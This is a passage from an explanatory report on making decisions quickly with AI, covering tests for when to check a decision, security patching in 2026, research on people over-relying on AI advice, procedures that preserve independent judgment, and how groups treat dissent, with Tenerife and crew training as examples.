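| Coupling | Nothing else happens until delivery | Software ends the old contract within a minute |
| How soon an error would show | The part is visibly the wrong size | The seal fails after six months |
| Cost of delay | Production stops on Friday without the part | Stock will last three months |

Reversibility is the most popular of these tests, but people often assume that a decision passes it. Tight Margins' *The GenAI Speed Trap*, a newsletter essay, argues that slogans such as "bias for action" amount to a claim that a decision is easy to reverse, and that the people repeating them rarely check whether it is. Even a real right to reverse a decision may be useless if the error appears after that right expires. For example, a thirty-day return policy offers little protection against a valve that leaks after six months.

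A firm should also apply the tests to any rule that its software uses repeatedly, such as one for choosing suppliers. It should review the rule slowly even if individual orders don't need a slow review.

*Six traps that sabotage your team's decision making*, from the consultancy McKinsey, recommends delegating small, familiar decisions and having a robust debate about large, unfamiliar ones. Familiarity is useful to consider alongside reversibility, because people usually check familiar work faster and better. But it is a poor substitute for reversibility, since a five-year contract binds even an experienced buyer for five years.

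A firm can often change a decision so that it passes the tests. It might order twenty valves before it orders two thousand, or keep the old supplier until the new valves have run for six months. AI can also make some mistakes easier to undo. If software can rebuild a badly designed report in an hour, the first version doesn't need a committee's approval.

### How long to keep checking

A simple model can show how the tests weigh against one another. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm has a finished draft and must decide how many hours, T, to spend checking it before acting. It wants to minimise its expected cost:

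Expected cost = cT + pLe^(−kT)

Here c is the cost of each hour's delay, p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, L is the loss if the firm acts on that error, and k is the rate at which checking removes errors. Each hour of checking raises the first term but lowers the second by reducing the remaining chance of error, pe^(−kT).

The firm should stop when another hour would cost as much in delay as it saves in expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = kpLe^(−kT), and therefore:

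T = (1/k) ln(kpL/c)

Suppose that p is 0.2, L is $1,000,000, c is $5,000 an hour and k is 0.5 an hour, so that each hour of checking removes about 39 per cent of the remaining chance of error. The best checking time is then about six hours. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Best checking time | Chance of error left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.0 hours | 1% |
| AI doubles the rate at which checking removes errors | 3.7 hours | 0.5% |
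| AI only speeds up drafting | 6.0 hours | 1% |
| AI drafts are twice as likely to contain an error | 7.4 hours | 1% |
| Delay costs five times as much | 2.8 hours | 5% |
| The possible loss is a tenth as large | 1.4 hours | 10% |

When AI improves checking, the firm can act sooner and make fewer mistakes. Faster drafting also brings the decision forward, but it is no reason to spend less time checking. With these numbers, a firm should act at once on any decision where the possible loss is $50,000 or less, because even the first hour of checking would cost more than it saves.

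An AI tool that makes more errors can still be worth using. If it saves three hours of drafting, the firm avoids $15,000 in delay costs. If it also doubles the chance of an error, the firm needs about 1.4 more hours of checking, which cost about $7,000. The firm still saves about $8,000, provided it does the extra checking.

The formula treats every hour of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong when there is a fixed deadline. Faster drafting can then make a decision safer by leaving more time for review. If a decision is due in eight hours and drafting takes five, the reviewer has three hours to check it, and a 4.5 per cent chance of error remains. If AI writes the draft in one hour, she can take the full six hours and still finish an hour early.

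AI can also have the opposite effect by filling the reviewer's queue, so that every hour she spends on one file holds up the others. This raises the cost of delay and moves the firm towards the row of the table where she checks for less than three hours and leaves a 5 per cent chance of error.

The model also assumes that enough checking would find any error, but some errors appear only in use, such as a seal that fails after six months. If a quarter of the possible errors are of this kind, she cannot reduce the chance of error below 5 per cent by reading. A small trial order would protect the firm better than another day of review.

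A firm will not know k or L exactly. In the starting case, checking for three hours less than the optimum adds about $20,000 to the expected cost, while checking for three hours more adds about $7,000. The firm should therefore err towards checking for longer. It should check for longer still if the loss could bankrupt it, because the formula accounts only for the average loss.

### Urgent security patches in late 2026

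These tests can be hard to apply when both delay and haste are dangerous, as with security patches, which are updates that close flaws in software. Attackers may exploit a flaw before the organisation installs the patch, but installing it without testing may break the system it was meant to protect.

Organisations face this choice more often because AI finds flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). When the cybersecurity professor Brett Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago, he used to let patches "bake in", waiting to see whether they broke anything for other users. Goldstein (2026) argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that organisations no longer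 have time for this. Waiting also works only if others install the patch first, so it would fail if everyone did it.

The case of PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, only partly supports Goldstein. PHP's developers released patches for two critical flaws on Wednesday, 21 October, after details leaked early. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) recommended the patches in an advisory. A security company saw attempts to exploit the flaws that same day, Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*.

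It was harder to tell whether any attempt had worked. Two other security companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. By Sunday several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. On Monday CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that successful attacks were confirmed by Tuesday.

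In hindsight, many organisations probably had a few days to test the fix. They could not have known this on the Wednesday, when a working attack might have appeared within hours. The harm from delay is therefore the hardest of the five tests to apply here, and people who sell security products have a reason to estimate it as high.

Haste also caused problems. On 17 November an internal NSA network for classified information went down. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP patching, after which some systems did "not come back up". Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report both accounts in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article on a run of outages that month. The government and the companies involved said there was no evidence that the outages were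 linked or caused by a cyberattack.

Hurried patching does not explain all of these outages. Microsoft traced its own partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The defect took months to show, so waiting a few more days would probably not have exposed it.

The strongest argument for sorting patches by urgency comes from figures that The Straits Times attributes to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. Of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. Some attacks go unnoticed, and nobody can predict perfectly which flaws attackers will exploit. Still, if an organisation treats every flaw as an emergency, most of the patches it rushes out will fix flaws that attackers never use.

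When attackers are already trying to exploit a flaw in a public web server, delay is risky because stolen data cannot be recovered. The organisation should test the patch for hours at most, or take the server offline while it tests. An internal machine that outsiders cannot reach can usually wait for a full test. Patches to network components need more care because so many systems depend on those components. The number of machines that receive a patch at once also matters, as the failure of an update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in 2024.

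### The argument over consensus

If most of a decision's time now goes on discussion, a firm may be tempted to stop seeking agreement. Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2026) recommend roughly this in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn't Work in the AI Era*. They argue that success will depend on how quickly a company notices signals, decides and acts. In their view, consensus slows the company down, and information becomes distorted as it passes through layers of management. They recommend giving small teams the authority to decide and using a scheme called OVIS, in which one person owns each decision, a few can veto or influence it, and others support it.

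Consensus has sometimes caused harm. Presidential's executives told Eisenhardt that consensus had in effect given everyone a veto. The Smith School of Business in Canada cites Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which crashed within hours of its launch in 2013. Several agencies and more than 55 contractors had worked on it, and technical decisions waited for months while they debated. But a project of that size could have failed for many other reasons.

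The research on speed supports giving each decision an owner, but it does not support dropping consultation. Eisenhardt's fast firms consulted the whole team and tried to reach agreement first. If that failed, one person made the final choice, much as in OVIS. Executives mostly wanted to be heard and did not mind somebody else deciding.

Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues defend joint decisions more directly in a later paper, *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, which combines data on 117 strategic decisions with six interviews. They argue that teams whose members constantly share information and decide together make better decisions faster, because people with the same facts spend less time on office politics and understand one another sooner. Their earlier survey also covered 117 decisions, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

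Donald Hambrick, who introduced the idea of such closely integrated teams, warned that they can also be slow and waste managers' time. He described executives sitting through long reports on unrelated work at twice-weekly meetings. Shepherd and colleagues reply that the teams they have in mind talk informally and almost continuously. AI summaries might replace many of those reports, but the decider would not learn from them which colleague has a doubt.

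For the valve purchase, the firm could put the head of purchasing in charge of the decision, give engineering a veto on safety grounds only, and ask finance for its view by Thursday. If they still disagree on Friday, she decides. This gives everyone a chance to object before she decides, and nobody can delay the order simply by withholding agreement.

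## Forming independent judgments before following the AI

Giving everyone a chance to object helps only if they have formed views of their own. Suppose the valve firm's AI writes a file that recommends a supplier on its first page. Engineering and finance read it, see nothing obviously wrong and agree. The head of purchasing now seems to have three independent opinions in favour, but all three may rest on the AI's misreading of a safety certificate.

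### What early advice does to judgment

People's estimates tend to move towards the first figure they see, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A recommendation can also narrow the options people consider. For example, people who are shown a recommended supplier may assess that one and never look for another. People who all read the same draft are likely to repeat its errors.

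Early advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

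In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a later one, with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one made people consult the AI a little less, and 17 per cent of their answers were correct. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many office programs, people declined to answer only 1 per cent of the questions.

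These experiments measure how people react to bad advice, not how often AI gives it. Several newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested both good and bad advice by secretly varying whether an AI assistant answered reasoning puzzles correctly. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, access to the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Most current systems would easily exceed that on most office work, so the case for independent judgment depends on the errors that remain and how serious they are.

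Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they gave half of the 485 people in their second experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure, but faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without the time limit.

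### How time pressure changes the weight of advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a deadline moves experts towards an AI's answer. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

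The researchers calculated the weight each expert gave to the advice as follows:

Weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). The change is small, however, and in this example would move her final estimate from 49.6 to 50.8 per cent.

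The measure is flawed because it also counts movement away from the advice. If she went from 40 to 30, the formula would give a weight of 0.25, though she had rejected the AI's view. People who judge an image again after two weeks will also change some answers for no particular reason. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction showed a similar rise in the AI's influence under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48.

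The AI's advice reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the advice did slightly more harm than good when experts judged whether a sample had the minimum 25 per cent tumour cells required for the genetic test. They abandoned a correct answer to follow the AI in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and abandoned a wrong one in 29. The countdown did not make the harmful switches more common, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points. The size of that increase is uncertain because there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

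Findings from other studies are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits strengthened anchoring on AI advice, another on consumer prices in which time limits made no difference, and others in which people under time pressure relied less on automation. One reason may be that time pressure can come before or after the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time available before and after the advice separately. Participants mostly kept their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of time before the advice depended on the task.

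A deadline may favour whichever answer a person already has, which would explain both findings. The pathologists saw the image and the AI's estimate together, so the estimate was the quickest answer available. Cao's participants had already committed to an answer, and a short deadline gave them little chance to change it. If a firm gives a reviewer forty minutes to form a view and one minute to read the AI's objections, she would therefore probably ignore most of them.

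### When people get the AI's help

Timing has a larger effect in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors responding to a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated the town's water. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model (GPT-4o) for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about their reliability, and lost points for invented information, repetition and writing errors.

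| Access to the language model | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had the model from the start clearly outperformed those who got it at the end, many of whom ran out of time to use it. With thirty minutes, people who started without the model scored higher. The differences between individual groups at thirty minutes could be due to chance, but the overall reversal between the two time limits very probably was not (p < 0.001).

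The extra twenty minutes raised scores by 3 to 4 points for people who began alone, but by only about 1 point for those who began with the model. People who began alone used the time to find about two more arguments that the model had not given them, while the others found almost none. People who had the model throughout recalled the main ideas of about two documents, compared with three for people without it. Extending a deadline to allow more thought may therefore help little if everyone has already read the AI's version.

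The score does not measure whether the decision was right, and a newer model would probably have produced better arguments. Still, the pattern supports using AI from the start when a decision is due in minutes, and delaying its use when there is time to read the file.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

Independence is valuable because people who err separately can outvote one another's mistakes. Suppose five people each judge a supplier correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all five, exactly four or exactly three of them are right:

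0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.33 + 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.94

Suppose five people decide by majority vote, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The group is then right 94 per cent of the time. If all five instead follow one adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group makes 20 mistakes in every hundred decisions instead of 6.

Most groups are somewhere in between. The next table assumes that each person sometimes copies the 80 per cent adviser and otherwise judges independently.

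| How often each person copies the adviser | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| A quarter of the time | 92% |
| Half the time | 86% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 81% |
| Always | 80% |

Occasional copying does little harm, but copying half the time loses more than half the benefit of using a group. Each reviewer is still right 80 per cent of the time in every row. A manager who checks reviewers one at a time would see no decline, because the loss appears only when they are wrong together.

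A group does better to follow the AI when the AI is more accurate than the group's independent majority. An AI that is right 97 per cent of the time is more accurate than the five people, whose majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If each of the five were right only 60 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 68 per cent of the time, and they would do better to follow an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time.

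Independent human checks can improve decisions even when the AI is more accurate than the people checking it. Suppose the firm follows the AI, which is right 97 per cent of the time, unless at least four of the five people, judging separately, disagree with it. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the firm will be right 98.6 per cent of the time, which cuts its mistakes by about half. Five people must review every file, so this makes sense only for high-stakes decisions.

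Real colleagues do worse than these sums suggest, because they share training, habits and documents. If a supplier forged its certificate, all five people and the AI may believe it. Reading it independently would not help much, and the firm would do better to have someone check with the body named on it.

### Procedures that protect independence

The simplest procedure is to write down a judgment before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. Nobody has yet tested this protocol on users, and the paper leaves open whether it would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people keep a wrong first estimate.

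People who form a judgment before seeing the AI's advice may cling to it, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI correctly contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time.

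Berger and colleagues recommend having someone else settle the disagreement. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right; the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with the first; or the AI is right, the first person is wrong and the second person agrees with the AI. If both people and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time, the result is about 90 per cent.

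Across the ten datasets, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because it made more use of the AI's correct answers. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right but overruled it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, but the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the procedure was more accurate overall. That average gain is not a good enough reason to adopt the procedure for a firm that mainly fears a rare, disastrous AI error.

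The procedure also fails when the people are poor judges. In one dataset, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. The formula gives 69 per cent for the combination, so following the AI would be much better. All these results also come from combining answers that people had given in earlier experiments, and someone who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree may judge differently.

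The second person is needed in a fifth to a half of cases. If a full check of a valve file takes forty minutes, that adds roughly 15 to 33 hours of work per hundred files. The firm can save its most experienced staff for this role. People with the weakest unaided results scored 17 points higher when paired with a strong second judge than with ordinary AI advice.

Delaying the advice is less formal because people don't have to commit to an answer. They read and discuss the file without the AI, then open its version. Zhi's thirty-minute results support this approach, and the ten-minute results show when to avoid it. Delaying the advice also takes longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure finished significantly faster when they saw the advice before answering than after.

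Requiring reasons for a decision helps only if the reviewer, rather than the AI, writes them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its written reasons. The reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. Requiring reviewers to write their own reasons is sensible because they must at least open the file, and colleagues can later see what they relied on, but this experiment did not test that requirement.

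Consulting several models takes little computing time, but someone has to read all the answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 per cent of the time. The 260 participants in this part of the study predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. Three advisers beat one by about 3 points on income and 4 on dating, with no clear gain on reoffending. Five were no better than one on any task.

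The AIs were persuasive when they agreed, even if they were wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one, compared with 60 per cent when one AI dissented. But a three-to-two split among five AIs confused people and did not improve their accuracy.

If the AIs' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five 84 per cent. But the researchers built all the advisers for each task from the same 500 training cases, so the advisers probably shared some errors. Commercial models may also share errors, because their makers draw on much of the same public text. A firm can test for this by giving several models old files with known outcomes and counting how often they are wrong on the same file.

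The time costs below are rough estimates for a valve file that takes forty minutes to check.

| Procedure | Extra time per file | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgment first | 5 minutes, plus reading the AI's view | Guards against bad advice, but people also reject good advice |
| Second person settles disagreements | 40 minutes, in a fifth to a half of cases | More accurate in all ten datasets, less so when the AI is wrong |
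| Delayed advice | The time spent working without AI | Better essays with 30 minutes, worse with 10 |
| Reviewer writes reasons | 5 to 10 minutes | Untested here; reasons written by AI did not help |
| Three models | 5 to 10 minutes of reading | Gains of 3 to 4 points in two tasks out of three |

No firm could practically do all of these on every file. They belong on the decisions that failed the tests for speed, such as the five-year contract. A buyer ordering a box of washers can just follow the AI.

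### How AI can widen deliberation

People who think alone also have blind spots. In Zhi's experiment, the researchers measured one-sidedness as the gap between the numbers of arguments for and against the settlement. Among people without AI, the gap was 2.5 in the ten-minute essays and 4.4 in the thirty-minute ones. With more time, they made more arguments, mostly for the side they had already chosen.

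Late access to the model reduced this. People who worked alone for twenty minutes and then used the model for ten wrote roughly as many arguments as those without it, but the gap was only 3.4. Eight of the 48 people in this group had at first argued only against the settlement. Consulting the model improved their deliberation, and they added an average of about two arguments for the settlement. One of them had simply asked the model for the pros and cons.

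AI can also produce alternatives and test assumptions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that managers can question a model repeatedly about trade-offs and what would happen if circumstances changed, which would cost far too much with human advisers alone. The valve firm could ask for five suppliers it has not considered, or ask which assumption would reverse the choice if it were false. (Asking the model to argue against the group's preferred choice is a form of devil's advocacy, which raises issues of its own.)

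The alternatives an AI suggests may be less varied than they look. Park compared versions of an open model before and after its maker trained it to follow values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. If every department consults the same model, they may all get the same priorities along with the same facts. Berger and colleagues also cite research in which people who used language models came up with ideas faster, but the ideas were more alike. It is therefore better for people to list their own options before asking the AI what is missing.

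The evidence for these benefits comes from people working alone, and the results may differ in meetings. Colleagues defer to one another and defend their departments, and an AI's list of pros and cons may not change that. But if they have written down their judgments separately, the AI can compare engineering's views with finance's and show whether they disagree about a fact, such as the failure rate, or about how much reliability is worth.

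Tsuchiya and Baba suggest a similar layout for conflicting advice from AIs, and warn that filtering out too much disagreement could make people rely on the result without thinking. The same could happen with a summary of human opinions. If four people favour a supplier and one engineer remembers its valves leaking, "broad support with some concerns" is accurate but leaves out the most important information, which is the leaks. Five short judgments take a few minutes to read, so the head of purchasing should read them as well as the summary.

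## Keeping objections possible when time is short

Faster decisions make it harder for people to raise objections, such as an engineer's concern that a supplier's valves once leaked. If she asks the five colleagues about to approve the supplier to read an old test report, they may each lose half an hour and blame her for it. She also needs time to build a case, because she may start with only a vague memory of the leak, while the AI's recommendation is already a finished document with figures. If software sends the order within a minute of approval, the firm may have acted before she is ready to object.

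An objection arrives in time only if:

time to notice + time to build a case + time to reach the decider < time until the firm is committed

Suppose she opens the file after a day, takes two days to find the report and waits another day to see the head of purchasing. Those four days fit within the ten that the firm used to spend on discussion and approval, but not within three. If AI finds the report in ten minutes, she needs only about two days, so the firm should give objectors the same tools as the people who draft recommendations.

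### How groups treat a dissenter near a deadline

In 1991, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster tested how deadlines affect the way groups treat dissenters. In their first experiment, groups of Israeli scouts had to agree on where to hold a camp. One member of each group was secretly working with the researchers. In some groups, this member argued for a place the others did not want, either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The scouts rated the dissenter more harshly when the disagreement came near the deadline. They did not turn against a collaborator who agreed with them, so general irritability does not explain the result. Two further experiments replaced the deadline with background noise, which also made people harsher towards dissenters.

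Kruglanski and Webster explained this by the need for closure, which *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) defines as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. People in this state want an answer as soon as possible and then hold on to it. According to *The Need for Closure*, the University of Maryland's summary of the research programme, time pressure, fatigue and noise all increase the need, and groups in which it is strong tend to develop autocratic leadership and reject members who disagree. An AI recommendation might appeal to such a group because it offers a definite answer at once, though these experiments did not involve AI.

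The scout experiment measured how people felt about a dissenter, not whether the group chose a worse camp or whether the dissenter would have kept quiet the next time. There is also no direct field evidence that dissenters fare worse in firms where AI has brought deadlines forward.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who began the research on this in the 1980s, modelled it by treating each person who knows a fact as a separate chance for it to come up. If each of n people mentions it with probability p, then:

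Chance that the group hears the fact = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, the group has an 83 per cent chance of hearing a fact that everyone knows and a 30 per cent chance of hearing one that only one person knows. If a shorter meeting halves each person's chance of speaking up, those figures fall to 56 and 15 per cent, a drop of a third for the shared fact and a half for the fact that only one person knows.

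Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, measured how much relevant information group members leave unsaid. They asked groups of three strangers in an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. Everyone could see four of them, and each person alone could see two of the other six. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's sheet made another candidate look better. Groups without help mentioned an average of only 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and 15 of 46 groups chose that candidate unanimously.

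People may also stay silent because they think speaking is pointless or dangerous. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* reports that people speak up when they expect it to affect decisions, and are less likely to hold back when they have psychological safety, the belief that nobody will punish them for speaking. A manager can therefore treat objectors kindly and still hear little from them if their objections never change the decision. UNC advises managers to explain what they did with an idea and, if they dropped it, why.

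### Groupthink

The best-known account of suppressed dissent is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in a 1972 book. Janis argued that members of close-knit groups may want to agree so much that they stop judging the alternatives properly. His examples included the US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved although some had private doubts. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own views at first, invite outside experts, and hold a second meeting to reconsider the choice.

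The evidence for Janis's full theory of groupthink is weak. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and relied heavily on memoirs and histories. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full model. Experiments have given mixed results on whether close-knit groups make worse decisions, but they better support the advice that leaders should not state a preference early. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly declassified records, and concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics and understated that of politics. On this view, Kennedy's advisers may have weighed the political damage of cancelling the invasion and misjudged it.

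A firm in a hurry can be at risk even if its teams are not close-knit. The members of Córdova's groups were strangers, and they still left most of their private facts unsaid. Janis's second meeting remains sensible for a five-year contract, but a firm that must decide by noon needs something quicker.

### Tenerife

The collision at Tenerife in 1977 shows how little time there may be to press a doubt. A bomb at another airport had diverted two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, to the island's small, crowded airport. The KLM captain was short of time because fog was closing in and new Dutch rules limited his crew's working hours. A captain who broke the rules risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

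At the end of the runway, the first officer warned that they did not have clearance from air traffic control. The captain told him to ask for it. The tower then cleared the aircraft for a route to fly after take-off, but not for the take-off itself. While the first officer was reading the route back, the captain began to accelerate. The first officer did not say that they lacked permission. He ended his message with "we are now at take-off", which the tower took to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position.

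The controller told the KLM crew to stand by just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the overlapping signals produced a whistle that made both messages hard to hear. Seconds later, the KLM crew could hear the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Nobody in the cockpit objected again. The collision, which killed 583 people, came 15 seconds after the engineer's first question, by the times in NOVA's annotated transcript, *The Final Eight Minutes*.

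The first officer's earlier objection had worked. He made it before take-off began and named exactly what was missing, which a radio call could supply. The engineer spoke about 21 seconds into the take-off roll and asked a question the captain could settle with one word. A call to stop would have been harder to dismiss, though by then it may have been too late.

The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, blamed the captain's actions and listed his growing tension over the time limit and the weather as a possible contributing factor. The investigators suggested that his prestige may have kept the other two crew members from pressing him, but nobody in the KLM cockpit survived to confirm this. Ambiguous wording and garbled radio messages also contributed. Both junior crew members did speak up, but they stopped too soon.

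### What crew training changed

Airlines responded to Tenerife and similar accidents with crew resource management, training in how a crew communicates, leads and decides. In the United States it grew out of an official recommendation after a 1978 crash near Portland, Oregon, in which an airliner ran out of fuel while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem. Captains learn to ask for doubts and answer them, and junior crew learn to state a doubt plainly and repeat it if necessary.

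There is fairly good evidence that crew resource management training changes how people behave. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The evidence on accidents is much weaker. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations and noted that the training's impact was still unknown. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined US naval aviation mishaps from 1997 to 2007 and found little sign that the training had affected the mishap rate, although aviators liked it and knew its content. Serious accidents are rare and have many causes, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. Still, a firm that copies the training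 can't assume it will have fewer disasters, though it should expect better conversations.

Researchers have also studied speaking up far more than listening. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* cites a review that found only 57 studies of how people respond to safety concerns, and notes that raising a concern is futile if listeners dismiss it. Researchers can now study both speaking up and listening in *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data*, a collection of 172 transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Because every flight in the collection ended in an accident, it cannot show how often a junior crew member's warning prevented one.

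### Making an objection quick

Several devices from hazardous work shorten the time that an objector needs.

A right to stop work lets anyone pause an activity before proving that something is wrong. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. The valve firm could put a button in its purchasing software that freezes an order for two hours. With the figures used earlier, an hour's delay costs $5,000 and a serious error costs $1,000,000, so each pause costs $10,000. The button pays for itself if more than one pause in a hundred prevents such an error:

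Break-even chance = cost of the pause ÷ loss prevented = $10,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 1%

The firm could therefore accept 98 false alarms in a hundred. If the possible loss were only $20,000, however, half the pauses would have to be justified, and the firm would do better to leave the button off small orders. The right is also of little use if people suffer for using it, so a manager should thank someone whose alarm turns out to be false.

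Fixed wording helps when someone has already ignored a first objection. Under the two-challenge rule, which hospitals borrowed from aviation, a person who gets no proper answer must state the concern again, and then go to someone more senior or take stronger action. Many hospitals teach staff three escalating phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The speaker does not have to invent a polite way to contradict a superior, and the listener knows that the last phrase means stop. At the valve firm, the rule could be that an order waits whenever someone says "I am challenging this a second time". People must practise the words and keep them for serious matters, or listeners will stop taking them seriously.

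For each large decision, the firm can also name a challenger to look for reasons against it. Colleagues are less likely to resent an objection from someone whose job is to object. The challenger needs the file at the same time as everyone else and a fixed place on the agenda, such as the ten minutes before the vote.

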